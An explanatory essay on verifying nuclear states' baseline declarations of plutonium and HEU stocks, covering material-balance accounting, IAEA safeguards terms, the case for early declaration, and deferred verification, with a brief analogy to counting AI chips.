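# Verifying that baseline declarations are complete: fissile material, AI chips, and the case for declaring early

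## Correct declarations and complete declarations

Fissile material can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. The two kinds that matter most for arms control are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. An enrichment plant makes HEU by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 per cent to 20 per cent or more. Every kilogram of either material has therefore passed through a particular plant on a particular date, while staff were on duty.

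A treaty that caps or cuts these stocks needs a starting figure from each state. States supply these figures in baseline declarations, their first formal statements of all the material they hold that the treaty limits. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, also includes the purpose in its definition, which is to let other states compare later information with the first figure and measure progress from it. Caughley's definition in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2016) includes locations, technical details and a due date, such as the day the treaty enters into force.

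No treaty yet obliges the nuclear-armed states to declare their military stocks. The obvious place for this duty is a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* (Podvig, Diakov and colleagues, 2017) examined such declarations for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. By then, talks on the treaty had made no headway for nearly 20 years, and one of the main disputes was whether it should cover existing stocks at all. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had published accounts of their military material, both voluntarily.

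Who would check the declarations is also undecided. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already inspects civil nuclear programmes, where neither the material nor the plant is secret, though the agency's members would have to pay for many more inspectors. For secret material, two nuclear-armed rivals might admit only each other's inspectors, but states without nuclear weapons would then have to trust that the two had not colluded. The group thinks others could also take part if inspectors use instruments that confirm agreed properties of an object without revealing its design.

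One convention counts 4 kg of plutonium or 15 kg of HEU as a weapon-equivalent, the material for one nuclear weapon. Glaser and Göttsche, two physicists who contributed to the UN institute's collection, estimate that the world's military stock at its largest, 240 tonnes of plutonium and 1,960 tonnes of HEU, would have made about 200,000 simple weapons. Under the convention above, the total is about 191,000. Any count of weapon-equivalents is rough because conversions vary. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, and one calculation in the same collection uses about 20 kg of HEU per weapon.

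### What inspectors can measure and what they must reconstruct

A declaration is correct when the material it lists exists in the amount, form and place stated. Anatoly Diakov, a Russian physicist and another contributor to the collection by Podvig and colleagues, says an entry should give the material's quantity, location, isotopic composition, and physical and chemical form. Inspectors go to the place, measure and sample what the state presents, and compare the results with the entry. They cannot do this with a single national total. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out, a state that declared only a total could show them the same batch at several sites, so they need the declaration to list identifiable batches at named locations.

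Diakov considers this relatively straightforward, at least in concept. In practice, a physical inventory of the whole stock would require some access to the material inside nuclear weapons, including deployed ones, and Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that any state would allow that. Even the average amount of fissile material in a weapon is secret. So a declaration can include a large quantity of material that inspectors could measure with existing methods but aren't allowed to access.

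A declaration is complete if the state left out nothing it had to declare. Inspectors can't establish this by weighing the material in front of them, however carefully, because there may be more somewhere else. To find hidden stores, states have relied on intelligence and on rights to demand inspections of suspect sites. But 300 kg of uranium metal takes up only about 16 litres (though its owner would have to keep it in well-separated pieces), and nobody can search a whole country for objects that small.

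On the programme's history, Diakov suggests that inspectors ask whether the state's declaration fits what they see today, how well they can validate the old records, and whether an unresolved discrepancy could conceal material that the state withheld. The records for an enrichment plant cover the uranium fed in, the enriched product and the depleted remainder. Those for a reactor cover fuel designs, operating temperatures, cooling-water flow and how much each batch of fuel was burnt. Where the records are thin or suspect, inspectors can turn to nuclear archaeology, which estimates past production from surviving plants, waste and documents.

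Inspectors can check a container by weighing it, which gives a number with a margin of error. To check that a declaration is complete, they have to judge whether the records, buildings, waste and recollections of retired staff from a programme they did not run are consistent with each other. Diakov considers this far harder for inspectors than compiling a complete declaration is for the state.

### The material balance

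The history can take the form of an account. Diakov writes it as:

Z = P − (T + W + NW)

Z is the stock the state holds now, and P is everything it has ever produced. The terms in brackets are removals: T for material used in tests, W for waste, and NW for non-weapon uses. In his view, a declaration of Z becomes verifiable when the state also declares the other four quantities, with their errors.

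Diakov sensibly wants P broken down by production site, with the methods and operating history of each, because a single total for P would be no easier to test than a single total for Z. The American plutonium account for 1944 to 2009, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative reprints, shows what the entries look like in practice. It starts from 111.7 tonnes, of which 103.4 tonnes came from production and the rest from research reactors, foreign countries and private industry. Diakov's formula has no separate term for such receipts, but his text allows for them.

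The American account puts 3.4 tonnes under T, which covers tests and wartime use. Even this removal, which looks like the simplest, is complicated, because a test does not always destroy all its material. The Soviet Union left significant amounts of plutonium in the ground at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, enough that the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan ran a joint programme, finished in 2012, to keep thieves from digging it up. According to Podvig, nobody has declared this plutonium to the IAEA, and it apparently appears in no national inventory.

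W, the waste, came to 7.8 tonnes in the American account, up from 3.4 tonnes in the edition that covered the years to 1994. The IAEA and the United States define waste differently. The IAEA stops tracking discarded material only when it is practically irrecoverable. The American rule requires that the material be safe from theft and diversion, and allows it to be returned to the active inventory. Some of the material declared as waste may therefore be recoverable, at a cost.

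The boundary of NW is similarly unclear. It includes material that reactors have consumed, but a state might also count material it has only reserved. The United States has set aside 128 tonnes of HEU for future naval fuel, which is over 8,500 weapon-equivalents and remains usable in weapons until it is irradiated. Negotiators would have to settle whether such a reserve belongs in Z or in NW, since otherwise two honest states with the same holdings could declare very different stocks.

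The remaining American removals, through radioactive decay, fission and transmutation in reactors, and transfers to industry and abroad, come to 2.8 tonnes. This brings total removals to 14.0 tonnes and the expected stock to 97.7 tonnes. The measured stock was 95.4 tonnes. Accountants call this gap the inventory difference, which is 2.4 tonnes here after an adjustment for rounding and classified items. It can result from poor measurement, clerical errors or unrecorded losses, as well as from theft or concealment.

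A figure for Z alone cannot show that a declaration is complete. Suppose a state declares 10 tonnes and inspectors find 10 tonnes. The true stock could equally be 10 tonnes, 10.3 or 15, because the inspectors have no independent reason to expect any particular total. Figures for P and the removals give them that reason. Podvig notes that, without those figures, independent analysts can still estimate most national stocks from public data and check whether a declared total is plausible. But the analysts then have to estimate P and the removals themselves, with less information than the state has.

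### An invented state with 10 tonnes

Take a state that declares 10 tonnes of HEU. Inspectors visit every declared site, open or scan every container and find exactly what the labels promise. The state also keeps 0.3 tonnes in a store that it has not declared, which is 20 weapon-equivalents. (The same weight of plutonium would be 75.)

The declaration rightly passes the check for correctness, because every entry in it is true. Weighing the material more accurately would not change the result.

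The check for completeness could fail. Say that the state really produced 14.0 tonnes, used 0.8 in tests, lost 0.9 to waste and burnt 2.0 in submarine reactors. If inspectors can establish those four figures, they will expect 10.3 tonnes, find 10.0 and ask about the difference. A state that has thought ahead will not give them the true figures, however. It can move the missing 0.3 tonnes into the waste column:

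| Tonnes of HEU | What happened | What the state declares |
|---|---|---|
| Produced (P) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Used in tests (T) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lost to waste (W) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Non-weapon uses (NW) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Present stock (Z) | 10.3 | 10.0 |

Now the declared balance closes, and the inspectors will catch the lie only if they can show that 1.2 tonnes never went to waste. That is hard to show because, as Podvig observes, removals mostly leave no physical evidence, whereas production leaves plants and materials that an expert can examine. The state could instead have understated its production by 0.3 tonnes, but then it would have had to reconcile the lower figure with the plant's feed records and anything nuclear archaeology might reveal.

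A gap of 0.3 tonnes would not prove that a state had cheated, either. If inspectors can estimate the waste only to within half a tonne, they cannot tell whether the gap comes from an honest state's careless records or a dishonest state's hidden store. The check is more useful when this error is small relative to the hidden quantity that would cause concern, and the error tends to be larger for states that have produced more material.

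### Where the two words come from

Correctness and completeness are terms from IAEA safeguards, the accounts and inspections the Agency uses to check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The template for safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the Agency's board approved it on 20 April 1971 as the basis for agreements with states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 62, such a state begins with an initial report of all nuclear material subject to safeguards, which is in effect a baseline declaration.

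For two decades inspectors concentrated on the material in those reports. They evaluated each facility separately and watched for undeclared production inside declared plants, but they did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. The template may have encouraged this approach, because paragraph 30 makes the Agency's technical conclusion a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each "material balance area", the unit for which operators keep a separate account. A site that the state never reported has no such account, so it cannot show a discrepancy.

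In 1991 the IAEA discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement in force. That September the Agency's governing bodies asked for a check on the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory, and in February 1993 its board called it "essential to verify the correctness and assess the completeness" of North Korea's first report. Whether or not the board chose the two verbs deliberately, they fit, because inspectors can verify what a country has declared but can only assess whether it has left anything out. By 1995 the board had stated that both checks should apply to every country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

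Some governments have since disputed that the Agency has this authority. The argument that it can and must verify both correctness and completeness begins with the text. In paragraph 1 the state accepts safeguards on "all" nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and paragraph 2 gives the Agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. During the negotiations, the drafters rejected one government's proposal to limit inspections to material the state had reported, and this is probably the strongest point in the argument. Paragraph 19 allows the board to act when the Agency cannot verify that no one has diverted material "required to be safeguarded", a wider category than material the state has listed. The access rules fit the same reading, because special inspections can cover places the state never mentioned. A state also cannot remove material from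 safeguards just by calling an activity military, because paragraph 14 requires it to inform the Agency and agree an arrangement with it if it wants the material for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel.

The dissenting governments reply that the board's decisions concerned particular countries, that some were only chairman's summaries, and that the power to look for undeclared material comes solely from the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplementary agreement that gives inspectors broader routine access. The first point is weak because South Africa and North Korea had signed substantively the same agreement as everyone else. The third conflicts with the dates, since the board was asking for checks on completeness several years before the protocol existed, and the protocol only provided better tools for that existing duty.

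Another objection is that nobody can prove a negative. Hans Blix, who led the Agency at the time, conceded that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a country had no undeclared activities. This limits what inspectors can conclude, but it is hardly a reason not to look. The Agency respects this limit by not reporting, as a matter of policy, that a country has no undeclared material unless the Additional Protocol is in force there.

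The larger gap for disarmament is that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have only voluntary agreements with the IAEA. These states hold most of the world's fissile material, but they have never been obliged to give anyone a complete initial report. A treaty on their stocks could adopt the IAEA's terms "correct" and "complete" and much of its method, but the drafters would have to create the obligation to report.

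The same distinction applies to a limit on AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI systems. Inspectors could count every chip in the data centres that a government opens to them and still not know whether another building holds more. To find out, they would need to know how many chips the country had made or bought and how many it had since exported, scrapped or lost to failure.

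## The case for declaring baselines before deep nuclear cuts

Until a treaty obliges them to declare their military stocks, the nuclear-armed states can choose when to do it. They could wait for a treaty that makes deep cuts and exchange baseline declarations on the day it enters into force. Since the early 1990s a number of physicists and arms-control specialists have argued that this would be too late. Their argument has four premises:

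1. A hidden stock of a given size matters more as permitted arsenals shrink.
2. The uncertainty about existing stocks is large in absolute terms, enough for hundreds or even thousands of weapons.
3. The evidence that could reduce this uncertainty is disappearing.
4. Confidence in a declaration builds up only over years of checking.

They conclude that states should declare their stocks, and preserve the evidence for the figures, well before deep cuts begin.

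### A fixed error and a shrinking arsenal

In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) worried that a country might keep back enough material for a dozen bombs "just in case", and that other countries' fear of this might delay disarmament even if it hadn't. A dozen bombs take 48 kg of plutonium. At the time, the United States and Russia had agreed to go from some 50,000 warheads to fewer than 10,000, and a dozen extra would hardly have changed the balance between them. Fetter wrote most about smaller countries, such as North Korea and South Africa, for which a dozen bombs would have been a large arsenal.

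The same problem reaches the large programmes once their arsenals shrink. The American plutonium account has an unexplained gap of 2.4 tonnes, or 600 weapon-equivalents. Suppose, as a worst case, that a state had hidden the whole amount and could turn all of it into weapons:

| Permitted warheads | 600 weapon-equivalents as a share of the limit | Possible total for a state that cheats |
|---|---|---|
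| 31,175 (the American peak, in 1966) | 2% | 31,775 |
| 4,000 | 15% | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 1,600 |
| 100 | 600% | 700 |

At a limit of 4,000, a rival could probably tolerate this possibility. It would still have thousands of warheads to retaliate with, and the cheating state would have taken a serious political risk to add 15 per cent to its arsenal. At a limit of 100, the cheating state would have seven times as many warheads as the honest one. A government that cannot rule this out has good reason to refuse the limit, or to sign and keep a secret reserve of its own. An honest partner can't easily reassure that government, because the partner doesn't know why its own records don't balance.

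Diluting or destroying fissile material under inspection shrinks a state's stock but leaves the uncertainty about how much it originally made unchanged. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) projected what this would mean for Russia. It took an outside estimate of Russian plutonium with a margin of 8 tonnes either way, and assumed that Russia would remove the material from military use at a pace meant to end in complete disarmament by 2050. Because the margin stayed the same throughout, other states could only narrow down the date when Russia ran out to a range of more than a decade. If inspectors had first measured past production at all the Russian production reactors, the range fell to about three years.

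Göttsche and Glaser, in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, expect monitoring to become more comprehensive as arsenals shrink. Podvig and colleagues mention a rule that illustrates how much stricter the standard could become. The Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how to inspect weapons material without exposing secrets, considered setting the threshold for a significant quantity at 1 per cent of a state's inventory. That is nearly a tonne, or about 240 weapon-equivalents, for the American plutonium stock of 95.4 tonnes, but only 4 kg, or one weapon, for a state with 100 plutonium warheads and no other plutonium. The 2.4-tonne gap is two and a half times the larger threshold and 600 times the smaller.

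Cuts on this scale would probably also have to include the smaller nuclear powers, and the large powers' errors look very large next to those countries' stocks. In the estimates Wood and colleagues collected, China's entire stock of weapon-grade plutonium was 1.8 tonnes, less than the American gap.

### What states have published and what remains uncertain

The United States and Britain published their accounts of military material in stages. The United States issued its plutonium account in 1996 and updated it in 2012. Its Department of Energy finished a similar history of HEU in 2001 but released it only in 2006, after the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, requested it under freedom-of-information law. The White House published further HEU figures in 2016.

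The United Kingdom first declared its defence stocks in 1998, in a single sentence that listed 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of HEU and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium. It published historical accounts of its plutonium in 2000 and its HEU in 2006.

As of 2017, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had published nothing comparable, though some of them release related figures. Nine states, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, agreed in 1998 to report their civil plutonium every year. France, like the United States and the United Kingdom, has also announced the size of its nuclear arsenal. Neither figure gives other states a baseline for military material, because civil reports exclude it and warhead counts can't be converted into tonnes while the amount in each warhead is secret.

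Wood and colleagues recall that when Fetter wrote in 1993, experts widely expected the United States and Russia to exchange declarations of their weapons material and then verify them. Of the two, only the United States issued a declaration.

In the accounts that states have published, the uncertainty appears as a gap. The American gap in HEU is 3.2 tonnes, or about 210 weapon-equivalents, in addition to the 600 in plutonium. The British gaps are about 70 weapon-equivalents of plutonium and 15 of HEU.

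For the others, it is the margin of error in outsiders' estimates, which is often far larger. The margin for Russian plutonium is 8 tonnes, or 2,000 weapon-equivalents, and for Russian HEU it is 120 tonnes, or 8,000. The Russian HEU margin is larger than all the HEU that countries other than Russia and the United States have ever produced. For French plutonium the margin is 1.8 tonnes, or 450 weapon-equivalents, and for Chinese plutonium it is half a tonne, or 125.

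These two kinds of figure are not really comparable. The margin of error for Russian plutonium comes mainly from outsiders' doubts about how powerful each reactor was and how long it ran at that power. Russian officials presumably know more about this than the outside researchers, so a detailed official account could remove much of the margin before any inspector arrived. This is a strong practical reason to declare early, because a declaration would take little effort and secrecy has added most to the largest uncertainties. Wood and colleagues therefore recommend a thorough accounting from records as the first step for HEU, if the records exist.

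The American figures, however, may be less accurate than they look. The HEU history reports production to five significant figures but gives no margin of error. The gap between the books and the measured stock can also be small by chance, if an error in the production figure cancels one in the removals. So the American account could be off by more than the 600 weapon-equivalents in the table.

### Why the checking has to start early

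Glaser and Göttsche warn that information will be permanently lost if states delay. States are dismantling closed plants and losing or destroying old records, and the people who ran the plants decades ago will not be available much longer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wants states to start now to preserve their records and, where possible, the plants themselves, and to interview retired staff while they can still explain what the records mean. It also wants states to take measurements and samples before they demolish a plant or dispose of waste.

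A government could preserve all this evidence in secret for 30 years and declare its stock afterwards. Some of the physical evidence would last that long. The isotope ratios that Wood and colleagues use to estimate a reactor's past plutonium output involve only stable or very long-lived isotopes, so a graphite core will be as informative in 2060 as it is now if somebody keeps it accessible. The loss of evidence is therefore a reason to preserve it, but isn't enough by itself to justify declaring early.

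A government learns what is missing from its records when it tries to write an account of its fissile material. While compiling its HEU history, the British Ministry of Defence found that many early records no longer existed, in some cases because companies had destroyed them once the legal 30-year period was over. The ministry reported in 2006 that this practice had stopped, but too late to help its review. A government that waits for a treaty before it attempts an account will discover similar gaps later, when fewer people are left who could fill them.

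The case for declaring baselines early, as well as preserving the evidence for them, depends mostly on the claim that confidence takes years to build. Glaser and Göttsche concede that even with ideal cooperation, the remaining errors could amount to enough fissile material for hundreds of warheads. Good accounting alone therefore won't be enough for other states to accept a cut to 100 warheads. They will need additional reasons to believe the declared figures.

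Glaser and Göttsche expect these reasons to come from repeated checks on increasingly detailed information. A state could first publish only its totals, which outsiders could compare with their own estimates. It could then add production figures for each year or each plant. Later it might hand over design data and operating records, and eventually let inspectors take measurements in the closed plants.

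Every addition to a declaration has to agree with the state's earlier statements and with what others can find out independently. For example, the spent fuel that left a reactor should match the spent fuel that arrived at the reprocessing plant. A state that has hidden material must keep more and more documents consistent with the lie. The state may also find it hard to predict what evidence others hold. In 1981 a French trade union published the annual fuel throughput and burn-up of two of the country's plutonium reactors, and analysts could use those numbers to test any figure France declares in future.

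Glaser argued in 2012 that such outside assessments can create more confidence than their large margins of error suggest, especially if states make their declarations early. One reason may be that a state that publishes early must commit to its figures before it knows what others will be able to check. It also has less to gain from lying because, as the table shows, a secret reserve of a few dozen weapons matters much less to a country with thousands of weapons than to one with 100.

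This slow build-up of confidence has a precedent. Canada, Germany and Japan already had extensive civil nuclear programmes when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Glaser and Göttsche, nobody planned to formally check that those countries' initial reports were complete, but the IAEA became confident in them as it applied safeguards year after year.

The precedent shows that an unverified baseline can become credible, but the nuclear-armed states would be a harder case. Their military programmes worked in secrecy and haste, generally with poorer records than civil plants under safeguards, and the states may want to keep the weapons they have made. Podvig thinks checking a country with large stocks and a long history of production could take decades and might never be complete.

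According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it can also take years to qualify an instrument for use in inspections, and states are more likely to accept methods they have helped to develop and test. If states first exchange baselines when a treaty on deep cuts enters into force, they will have to do all of this while already giving up weapons.

An early declaration can contain very little information. Mona Dreicer, who wrote the chapter on baselines in the volume by Göttsche and Glaser, suggests that states start by declaring their total warheads, HEU and separated plutonium, and accept that nobody could verify these totals at first. A state unwilling to reveal its total stock could declare the output of a single plant, which Glaser and Göttsche think would be enough to try out the verification methods.

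In an appendix to Dreicer's chapter, Sébastien Philippe proposes a way for a state to commit to detailed figures without disclosing them. The state would hand over a complete declaration in secure form at the start and reveal parts of it to inspectors only as the agreement required. This would ease much of the worry about secrecy, but the state would still have to compile an honest and complete account first.

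### Honest errors and old material

The main objection to this argument is that it treats bookkeeping errors as if they were weapons. Podvig notes that gaps are common in nuclear accounting, and Glaser and Göttsche themselves say it is unclear whether the missing 2.4 tonnes of American plutonium ever existed.

The British HEU audit found 21.86 tonnes, 0.22 tonnes more than the 21.64 implied by the account. A surplus would not suggest a hidden stock, yet this one apparently had the same mundane causes that produce shortfalls, such as missing or unclear records and inexact measurements in the early years.

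To get from the permitted 100 warheads to the 700 in the table, a state would also have to shape the hidden plutonium into components, assemble the warheads and fit them to missiles or aircraft, all without anyone noticing. A hidden batch would add little to what the largest powers can do today. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that existing fissile material far exceeds what current arsenals need, so the United States and Russia could each build more weapons without touching a secret store.

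The objection is correct that 600 weapon-equivalents is not an estimate of how many weapons anyone has hidden. But a treaty partner has to decide what it can rule out, and Fetter argued that fear of a hidden stock can obstruct disarmament even when the suspected country is honest.

The point about old material weakens as arsenals shrink. Fetter describes fissile material as by far the most difficult and expensive part of a weapon to produce. A state that has recently disarmed would still have its designs and many of its specialists, so a hidden store would spare it the slowest step in rearming. Wood and colleagues doubt that the stock of material can remain irrelevant to the number of weapons as the American and Russian arsenals fall. Today's surplus matters less in the long run because, once both countries had disposed of their declared material, a hidden store would be the quickest way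 to rearm.

Wood and colleagues go too far when they say that uncertainty about fissile material leads "inevitably" to increased risk. With thousands of warheads on each side and tonnes of declared surplus, another 2.4 tonnes would make almost no difference. At 100 warheads, their argument is much stronger. Between those levels, the risk depends on how well inspectors can monitor missiles, aircraft and assembly plants, because good monitoring would give other states time to react before hidden material became usable weapons.

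Diakov leaves governments to judge how small arsenals can become before an accounting error is intolerable, a threshold no calculation determines. They will weigh the technical findings against how much they trust each other and what they expect to gain from the agreement.

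## Two alternatives: limiting only future production, and declaring now but verifying later

Because old stocks are uncertain, some governments want a treaty to ban only new production and let each state keep what it has already made. Podvig has proposed instead that states declare their old stocks now, but that inspectors check the weapons material only when it leaves the weapons programme, perhaps decades later.

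### A ban on new production

Both ideas are part of the debate over the fissile material cut-off treaty, which would end the production of fissile material for weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed a mandate for the talks based on a report by the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon. The mandate allowed governments to raise the issue of existing stocks during the negotiations, and they have argued ever since about what that permits. People who want to leave open whether the treaty should cover existing stocks abbreviate its name as FM(C)T, with brackets round the C for "cut-off".

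During the 2010s the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India all preferred a treaty limited to future production. Pakistan insisted on covering past production and blocked the start of negotiations. Many states without nuclear weapons, including Egypt and Brazil, also wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks. India's much larger plutonium stock helps to explain Pakistan's position. According to estimates that Podvig and colleagues reprint, at the end of 2014 India had 5.7 tonnes of plutonium outside its civil stock and Pakistan had 0.19 tonnes. A ban on new production alone would preserve this thirtyfold difference, though the two countries had almost the same amount of HEU, just over 3 tonnes each.

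According to Diakov, some of the states that would exclude old material say the 1995 mandate, read strictly, covers only future production. Others fear that a wider treaty would not win enough support, or that nobody could verify it effectively.

Verifying a ban on future production would require very little historical information. Inspectors would monitor every enrichment and reprocessing plant that could make fissile material, whether or not it was doing so, and would account for everything produced after the treaty entered into force. Poorly kept records from 1955 would not affect verification, because no treaty obligation would depend on them.

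Diakov gives several reasons for these doubts. The American and Soviet programmes ran for more than 50 years, and each site changed its technology and accounting methods many times. Inspectors would have to piece together information, some of it poorly recorded, from several periods, plants and technologies. Nuclear-armed states would probably also refuse at first to declare how much material their weapons contain, so the declaration would omit the material that matters most. He writes that these problems give grounds for believing that inspectors will never establish completeness "and therefore that verification can never be truly effective".

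Supporters of a wider treaty reply that a production ban would leave existing stocks untouched. Most nuclear-armed states stopped making fissile material for weapons after 1980, so the ban would mainly oblige them not to resume. Glaser and Göttsche estimate that the military material still available would make more than 150,000 weapons. A state could build new warheads from its existing stock without producing more material. Supporters argue that a narrow treaty would therefore do little to make disarmament irreversible and would give states without nuclear weapons little reason to join.

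A narrow treaty would still make the old stocks somewhat easier to check later. Cumulative production for weapons would stop growing, and inspectors would gain access to some plants that had made weapons material. States could also declare their stocks voluntarily, and other governments could compare the figures with their own intelligence. But Podvig and colleagues expect such declarations to remain essentially unverifiable unless the treaty contains specific provisions on past production.

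If the treaty covers old material, Diakov suggests that the parties accept a less complete declaration at first. Each state would first declare its total weapons-usable material. Later declarations would correct this total and add detail, on a timetable the parties would negotiate. Inspections would start with the less sensitive material and reach the rest through successive agreements. In the meantime, he wants scientists from different countries to work together on ways to record and verify material, especially material in secret forms.

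These phased declarations resemble the gradual disclosure that Glaser and Göttsche recommend. Podvig and colleagues think a gradual approach is probably the only one that nuclear-armed states would accept. But it may not suit a binding treaty, which would presumably have to specify what states report and what inspectors check from the day it enters into force. A phased process leaves much of this to later agreements, and a state could complete the first phase but refuse to negotiate the second.

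### How deferred verification would work

Deferred verification would bring the whole stock under the treaty from the start. Podvig and Joseph Rodgers set out the details in *Deferred Verification* (2017), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

The proposal relies on the most secret material also being the best measured, which it probably is. Plutonium is hard to measure in a solution, a pile of scrap or a drum of waste, but a finished warhead component is a single object, and its owner probably knows to the gram how much it contains. In the American account, weapons in military custody and the weapons and components at the Pantex plant in Texas contained 67.7 of the 95.4 tonnes of plutonium. UNIDIR believes the United States could publish this figure much more precisely without revealing how much plutonium goes into one warhead, because the figure combines weapons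 in service with retired ones and loose components. If the weapons material is known that precisely, the unexplained 2.4 tonnes must have arisen almost entirely in the production plants and the waste.

The state first divides its nuclear complex into two segments. The closed segment contains all its warheads, including reserve and retired ones, their components, and any other material in a secret form. The open segment contains civil material, waste, burial sites, and every plant that has produced fissile material or could do so, including those that closed decades ago.

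The state then declares two totals. The figure for the closed segment has to be exact, so it must exclude waste and anything else the state cannot measure accurately. The figure for the whole stock is the state's best estimate, which it may correct as inspectors work through the open segment. Such corrections can be large. The United States first announced that it had produced 994 tonnes of HEU, based on management reports, and later raised this to 1,045 tonnes after an analysis of the material accounts. The extra 51 tonnes equal 3,400 weapon-equivalents. UNIDIR sensibly says that states should not be penalized for such corrections, since that would discourage them from looking for their own mistakes.

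Inspectors start work in the open segment immediately. They do not inspect material in the closed segment, and the state doesn't have to tell them which sites belong to it. They will gradually learn where the boundary is as they ask to see more of the nuclear complex and the state refuses some requests. They may need limited access to some closed sites to confirm that there is no production equipment inside.

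After the declaration, nothing may enter the closed segment. All new production, even HEU for submarine reactors, goes into the open segment under inspection. The state may use the material already in the closed segment for weapons, and may dismantle, repair and rebuild warheads there. It may not operate a reactor there, because irradiation would change the amount of fissile material and the account would no longer be exact.

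When the state no longer needs some of this material, it converts the warhead components into a form that reveals nothing about their design and sends the material to the open segment. Inspectors then measure its mass and isotopic composition directly. If the composition is secret, the state can first mix in other plutonium that was also in the declared total. An agreement between the United States and Russia on surplus plutonium allowed such mixing. Mixing would not work for submarine fuel, which has to meet strict specifications. Inspectors would instead measure that HEU before it entered a reactor, using the treaty's procedure for newly made naval fuel.

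Inspectors subtract each removal from the declared total, and after the last one the balance should be zero. The state then opens its former weapons sites so inspectors can confirm that nothing is left.

Deferred verification avoids one of the hardest problems in warhead inspection. Instruments that protect a warhead's design can show that a container holds more than an agreed minimum mass, but they are built to hide the actual mass, so inspectors can't use them to compile an account. If verification were deferred, inspectors would not need to measure, count or locate warheads, or watch them being dismantled. A state could also keep its weapons for as long as it felt it needed them.

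States would have an incentive to put as much material as they could into the closed segment before declaring it. UNIDIR admits this, but points out that almost all the material in nuclear-armed states is already closed to inspectors.

Russia could try the arrangement in a single building. Its storage facility at the Mayak plant contains about 25 tonnes of plutonium from weapons and apparently nothing else, and Russia knows accurately how much is in each container. It could declare the exact total, let inspectors measure the plutonium as it entered a fuel factory, and finally show them that the store was empty. Russia's agreement with the United States on surplus plutonium would have been a natural framework for this, but Russia suspended it in 2016. UNIDIR suggested that Russia could still invite the IAEA to monitor the work, or publish the figures on its own.

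### False figures for the closed segment

The invented state from the earlier example has 10.3 tonnes of HEU left from past production, including 0.3 tonnes in a secret store. Suppose its closed segment contains 8.0 tonnes and its open segment 2.0 tonnes. In the earlier example, the state hid the secret store by exaggerating its waste. Under deferred verification, it can hide the store more easily by declaring 8.3 tonnes in the closed segment. It can then report its production, tests, waste and submarine fuel truthfully. The inspectors calculate that the state should have 10.3 tonnes, find 2.0 in the open segment, add the declared 8.3 and see no discrepancy.

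The lie causes no difficulty until the state disarms completely:

| Stage | HEU that inspectors measure leaving the closed segment (kg) | Balance in the account (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial declaration | – | 8,300 |
| First group of warheads dismantled | 3,000 | 5,300 |
| Second group dismantled | 3,000 | 2,300 |
| Last group dismantled | 2,000 | 300 |
| Inspectors enter the former weapons sites | 0 | 300 |

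The account shows 300 kg, or 20 weapon-equivalents, but the sites are empty. Errors in the waste figures could explain a gap of this size in the open segment, but it would be hard to explain innocently in the closed segment, where the state gave an exact total and the inspectors measured everything that came out. A small honest error is possible there, because some of the material may pass through solutions or alloys when the state rebuilds ageing warheads, but an error of nearly 4 per cent would be much harder to believe.

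The example suggests that overstating the closed segment can benefit a state, although UNIDIR says it does not seem to. The false 300 kg hides the gap in the national balance for as long as the state has weapons, which could easily be 30 years. It would also let the state add 300 kg of new material to the closed segment without creating a discrepancy in the final account, if it can get this material past the inspectors at its production plants. If the state changes its mind, it could put the secret store back and send out the full 8,300 kg without having to explain anything.

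The final balance would expose the lie only if the state emptied the closed segment. A state that permanently keeps a few dozen warheads will never do so. This is a serious limitation at an agreed level of 100 warheads. Podvig and colleagues allow for an earlier check if the state opens the closed segment to a complete physical inventory. But that would require access to the remaining warheads, which deferred verification is meant to avoid.

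UNIDIR worries more about a state understating its closed segment. Suppose the state has no secret store, keeps 8.3 tonnes in the closed segment and declares 8.0. Inspectors who can reconstruct past production accurately enough will expect a total of 10.3 tonnes, not the declared 10.0. If their estimate is too rough to reveal the difference, they have another chance to detect it at the end, when the declared 8.0 tonnes have come out and the balance is zero, but 0.3 tonnes remain inside.

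UNIDIR says that inspectors would "inevitably" discover any extra material when the state opened the closed segment. But the state could first move the surplus to an undeclared store. For decades, nobody outside the government will have watched the segment's boundary, or even known exactly where it runs, and 300 kg of uranium metal takes up little space.

### Material outside both segments

A store that was never in either segment is harder to find. If the state truthfully declares 8.0 tonnes in its closed segment and keeps the other 0.3 tonnes elsewhere, exactly 8,000 kg will leave the closed segment over the years and the account will balance. The only evidence of the hidden HEU is in the history of the open segment, where production minus removals should give 10.3 tonnes but the state has declared 10.0. The state can again attribute the difference to waste.

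Deferred verification therefore works without access to warheads but does not solve the completeness problem in the open segment. UNIDIR acknowledges that closing the material balance there is the most challenging part. It proposes that inspectors compare the records with measurements at old production plants, and that they have rights much like the IAEA's under the Additional Protocol to search for undeclared material.

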